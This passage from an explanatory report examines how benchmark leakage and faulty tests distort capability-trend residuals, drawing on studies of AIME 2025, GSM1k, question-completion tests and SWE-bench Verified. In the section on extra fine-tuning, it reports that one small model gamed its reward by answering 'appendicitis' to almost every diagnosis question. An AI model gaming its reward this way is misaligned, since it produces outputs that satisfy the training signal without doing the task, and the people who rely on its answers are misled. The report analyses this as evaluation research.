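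The published scores came from other teams' tests, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the change. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. In their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the base version's score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the tuned version's fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap narrowed mostly because the base version improved.

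For many of these models, the adjustment is also similar to the treatment being studied, because their developers had used reinforcement learning on mathematics and Wang and Heckel then trained the base model the same way. The result is good evidence that the base model could reach similar scores with little outside help. It is weaker evidence for their suggestion that the original gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning, since the extra training may also have made the base model's reasoning more reliable.

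The same method can reveal ability behind an unusually low score. On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% before the extra training, worse than guessing among the four conditions, and 42.3% after it. The step with labelled examples was essential for some models. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because giving consistent answers was enough to earn the reward.

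Majority voting does not suit programming, where two correct programs can look completely different, and Wang and Heckel have not tried the method on agent tasks. Programming and agent tasks are two of the areas where recent frontier models have improved most. The three studies also used only models with publicly available weights. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt point out that some commercial providers do not make it easy to fine-tune their models. Outside researchers therefore cannot readily use this kind of experiment to explain a jump by a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

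## Tests for leaked benchmark questions

Outside researchers often cannot fine-tune a closed model, but they can usually look for leakage by asking it new questions. A large residual alone is a poor test, because leaked questions can raise a model's score without moving it off the trend.

### How leakage changes a fit

If leakage raises every model's score on a benchmark by 0.4 logits, enough to turn 40% into 50%, the fitted trend rises by the same amount and no residual changes. A new model that had never seen the questions would then be 0.4 logits below the trend and might look weak.

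Something like this may have happened on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues examined it alongside the second version, which they used for their capability boundaries. On the first version, the best scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply at first, but by the third of four periods all six benchmarks had stopped improving, and extra pre-training compute clearly helped only on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks were either too old or badly contaminated. It is impossible to tell which from the curves alone, because small models can catch up with large ones both when questions are easy and when they have leaked.

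If leakage raises only one model's score by 0.4 logits, and models usually scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, that model moves up by 0.8 standard deviations. About 21% of models without leakage would be at least that far above the trend. A model that would otherwise have been 0.4 logits below the trend would be exactly on it.

Leakage can also affect the prediction. For example, an index might average a model's logits on four equally difficult benchmarks. Without leakage, the model would score 50% on each, so its true capability is 0. If leaked questions add 1.2 logits on one benchmark, that score rises to 77%. The average rises to 0.3, and the index predicts 57% on every benchmark. The table shows the effect as more of the four benchmarks leak.

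| Leaked benchmarks | Estimated capability | Predicted score | Residual on leaked benchmarks | Residual on a clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 57% | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 65% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 77% | 0 | −1.2 |

The model looks like a specialist when two benchmarks have leaked, but it fits the index perfectly when four have. In the second case, the problem appears only on a new test, where the model scores 50% instead of the predicted 77%. An analyst could easily blame that gap on the new test instead of the leaks.

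Leaving the suspect benchmark out of the capability estimate would restore the full 1.2-logit residual only in the first row, where the other three benchmarks are clean. Combining many benchmarks averages out the faults of each, as Kearns hopes, if the errors go in both directions. But leakage usually raises scores, so adding more leaked benchmarks would not cancel it.

### A before-and-after test on AIME 2025

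Leakage too small to notice in one model may be visible in a group average. With 25 exposed and 25 unexposed models, and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits within each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.14 logits. A shift of 0.4 logits would be nearly three standard errors.

Zhang and colleagues used this idea on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on its questions. The researchers predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older benchmark that all the models could have seen, and checked whether the later models did better than predicted.

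Their reason for expecting a straight line is that both scores should follow S-shaped curves in pre-training compute. With z for log compute, A for the AIME score and M for the MATH-500 score,

logit(A) = a₁ + b₁z

logit(M) = a₂ + b₂z.

Solving the MATH-500 equation for z and substituting it into the AIME equation gives

logit(A) = (a₁ − b₁a₂/b₂) + (b₁/b₂) logit(M).

The regression adds a term for release date:

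logit(A) = α + β logit(M) + γP + ε,

where P is 1 for models released after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. If AIME questions leaked into later models, γ should be positive. To avoid comparing very weak models with very strong ones, the researchers kept only the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups covered, which left 90 models.

The estimated shift was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores but say modest leakage remains possible. Their text gives neither the size of the shift nor a confidence interval.

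The p-value gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the test was two-sided, the estimate was about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and a 95% interval would extend to almost 2.4 times the estimate. With, for example, 45 models in each group and a scatter of 0.5 logits, the standard error would be about 0.105, the estimate 0.15 and the upper limit 0.36. A shift of 0.36 logits raises a score of 40% to 49%, so even under these fairly favourable assumptions the test could not rule out leakage that raised scores by nine points per model.

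Leakage in only a few models would be even harder to find. If five of the 45 later models gained a full logit each, the group average would rise by just 0.11 logits. Developers had probably finished collecting training data for some later models before the exam took place, which would make any average gain even smaller. The test also cannot detect leakage in models whose MATH-500 scores fell outside the shared range.

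Using MATH-500 as the predictor causes another problem, because its questions have leaked too. If the leak raised every model's MATH-500 score by the same amount in logits, only α would change. But if later models gained more from it, the regression would predict AIME scores that were too high for them, which could hide the effect of any AIME leakage. If earlier models gained more, γ would be positive even if nobody had trained on AIME questions.

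A positive shift could also have a cause other than leaked questions. Many developers were training models to reason at length in early 2025, and this may have helped more on competition problems than on MATH-500, where strong models had little room left to improve. The stated reason for the straight line is also weak, since Zhang and colleagues themselves found no relationship between compute and scores on the hardest MATH problems or a mock AIME among frontier models. The two scores could still be related through a shared mathematical ability, but that relationship might change as training methods change.

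### Writing new questions for GSM8K

Researchers can look for leakage more directly by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on both sets, while one that relies on remembered answers should do worse on the new questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. The revised version of their new set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 questions. Paid annotators wrote the questions without using language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K questions that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many steps. Other annotators solved the new question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They also removed questions until the sizes of the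 answers matched those in GSM8K, because models tend to make more mistakes with large numbers.

The researchers tested about 60 models on both sets, using the same prompt with five worked examples from GSM8K's training questions. The table gives the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k in the revised results. A negative number means the model did better on the new questions.

| Models | Number tested | Drop in percentage points |
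|---|---|---|
| Yi (chat versions) | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | −1.1 to 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

The standard error of a drop is about two points for a model that scores near 50%, so a three-point drop in one model could easily be chance. But all six Phi models and nine of the ten Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, and the researchers gave more weight to such family patterns than to single results. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

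Phi is far above the compute trend, but leaked GSM8K questions do not explain its lead over Llama-2-7B in school mathematics. Phi-1.5 scored 32.4% on GSM8K and 27.4% on GSM1k, while Llama-2-7B, which took far more compute to train, scored 14.1% and 11.6%. Phi-1.5's lead is therefore almost the same on the old questions (1.07 logits) as on the new ones (1.06 logits). The comparison cannot rule out leakage on MMLU or HumanEval. It also cannot show whether Phi's advantage comes from better data or from a lot of practice on similar problems, because such practice should help equally on GSM1k, which copies GSM8K's style.

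### How stable the GSM1k results are

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, reported larger drops. The largest was 13 points, compared with 8 in the revision. Xwin-Math-13B's drop shrank from 10.2 points to 6.4, and Yi-34B-Chat's from 7.2 to 3.5. The number of questions also fell from 1,250 to 1,205, too small a change to explain the difference. Xwin-Math-13B originally scored 52.9% on GSM1k. Even if it had missed all 45 extra questions, removing them would have raised its score only to 54.9%, but its revised score is 59.6%. Its GSM8K score also changed, from 63.1% to 66.0%, so the researchers probably also changed how they ran or marked the tests.

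Individual drops also depend on the prompt. In a second run, the worked examples in the prompt came from outside GSM8K and used a different answer format. Phi-2's drop shrank from 6.3 points to 3.4, and the drop for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B shrank from 6.2 to 2.3. The drop for an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

The oddest case is DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which scored 19% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76% with the other. It did 3.1 points better on the new questions than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, but 6.4 points worse with the other. The marking program counts a correct answer as wrong if its format is unexpected, which may explain the low score with the standard prompt. A leakage test is hard to interpret when most of a model's errors may be format errors.

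### Why a drop is not proof of leakage

To check whether leaked questions caused the drops, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. A model usually assigns more probability to text it has seen in training. They divided the log-probability by the number of characters so that they could compare models that split text into tokens differently. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03), which suggests that memorisation played some part but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

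Some models were exceptions to this pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, although it assigned relatively low probability to the GSM8K questions. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that judged individual steps of a solution, and the researchers suspect that information about GSM8K solutions leaked through the reward model. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although they assigned high probability to the questions and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data.

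So a model can overfit a benchmark without seeing its questions. For example, a developer might collect training data that closely resembles the benchmark, or save many versions of a model during training and release the one with the best benchmark score. Picking the best of many versions is another form of the winner's curse, and some of the gain would disappear on new questions. A model can also see a few benchmark questions without any noticeable effect on its score.

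The absence of a drop doesn't prove that the training set was clean either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the researchers doubt that the company took special care to remove GSM8K from that model's training data alone. They think it more likely that strong models can solve new problems of this kind whether or not they have seen the old ones.

### When the new questions are harder

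If the new questions are simply harder, every model will do worse on them, and the result can look like leakage. Let L be the amount by which leakage inflates a model's score on the old set and D the extra difficulty of the new set, both in logits. Then

drop = L + D.

L and D cannot be separated with only one model. A difference in difficulty also changes percentage scores by different amounts, depending on where a model starts. If D is 0.2, a model with no leakage falls from 50% to 45%, but one that starts at 90% falls only to 88%. A chart in percentage points could then suggest that mid-level models had memorised the test and that the best models had not.

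The GSM1k researchers checked the difficulty in several ways:

- They showed 19 people groups of four GSM8K questions and one GSM1k question and asked them to find the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many questions as they could. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new questions may be slightly easier. With so few people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 questions, and GSM1k could also be several per cent harder.
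- They tested models whose training data was older than GSM8K and found little difference. This check is weak, because the largest GPT-2 model scored below 1% on both sets and had almost no room to fall.

Comparing the suspect model with a clean one is a stronger check, because subtracting the clean model's drop from the suspect's removes D and leaves L. The two models should have similar scores, since harder questions may not affect weak and strong models equally. Llama-2-70B scored 55.2% on GSM8K and lost 0.8 points on GSM1k, while Phi-2 scored 56.6% and lost 6.3. In logits, the drops were 0.03 and 0.25, so a difference in difficulty that affected both models equally could account for only a small part of Phi-2's drop. Llama-2-70B may not be clean, but if it had leaked questions too, Phi-2's leakage would be even larger than this estimate.

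New questions also have to stay out of training data for the test to keep working. Testing closed models meant sending GSM1k to their developers' servers, so the researchers held back a few extra questions in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by the end of 2025. Once it is public, it can leak into training data as GSM8K did.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of old questions from ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. This method keeps the content the same, but it mainly tests whether a model is used to the format.

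### Asking a model to finish the question

Wu and colleagues ran their question-completion test on five benchmarks besides MATH-500. The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
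| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams are useful to compare because they have the same format and should be about equally difficult. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 questions from 2024 but none from 2025, which were published after the model's release. Public benchmarks are not always memorised, however, since the Qwen models completed almost none of Minerva Math, which is older than they are.

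The researchers also checked whether the models gave the right answer when given only part of the question. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", supplied the missing condition word for word, and solved the problem.

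A test like this needs a comparison with questions that the model cannot have seen, because some endings are easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 exactly and Llama 3.1 8B completed three. Both models came out before the exam, so they could not have memorised the questions.

Even when the test shows that a model has seen questions, it doesn't measure how much this raised the model's score. Suppose a model scores 70% on MATH-500 and has memorised the answers to 53.6% of the questions. If it could have solved all of those anyway, its clean score would still be 70%. If it could have solved none of them, its clean score would be 16.4%. If the memorised questions are as hard as the rest, its clean score would be about 35%, which is the share of the other questions it solves (16.4/46.4). A residual on MATH-500 could therefore come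 almost entirely from real ability or almost entirely from memorisation.

The arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated for their random-reward experiment can have any number of steps, so researchers can control the difficulty precisely. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased. But long arithmetic expressions are too different from MATH-500's questions for the two scores to be compared. Researchers can use the generated problems to test whether a training method improves calculation, but not to measure how many of the model's points on MATH-500 came from leakage.

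### Leaked problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks have another problem, which is that the tests used to grade solutions can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software problems and runs test code on their solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

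The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems on which models did badly, and faulty tests are one reason they do. Even so, at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, have faulty tests.

Faulty tests lower scores and leakage raises them, but faulty tests can also increase the advantage a model gets from leakage. Suppose a test requires a particular function name that the problem description never mentions. A capable model that has not seen the problem will usually fail, while one that has memorized the original solution can pass. Near the top of the benchmark, a few extra points may then depend more on memory than on skill. A score well above 84% would therefore be worth checking for leakage, although some faulty tests may reject only unusual solutions, so a model could pass them without having seen the problem.

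The audit also makes residuals on this benchmark harder to interpret. Claude models did better on it than their general capability predicted, which could reflect specialisation in coding, exposure to the problems, or a tendency to write solutions in the style the tests accept. New coding problems could help separate these explanations, but researchers would have to check the new tests as carefully as the old ones. If they removed faulty tests from the new set only, scores on that set would tend to rise, which could hide a drop caused by leakage.
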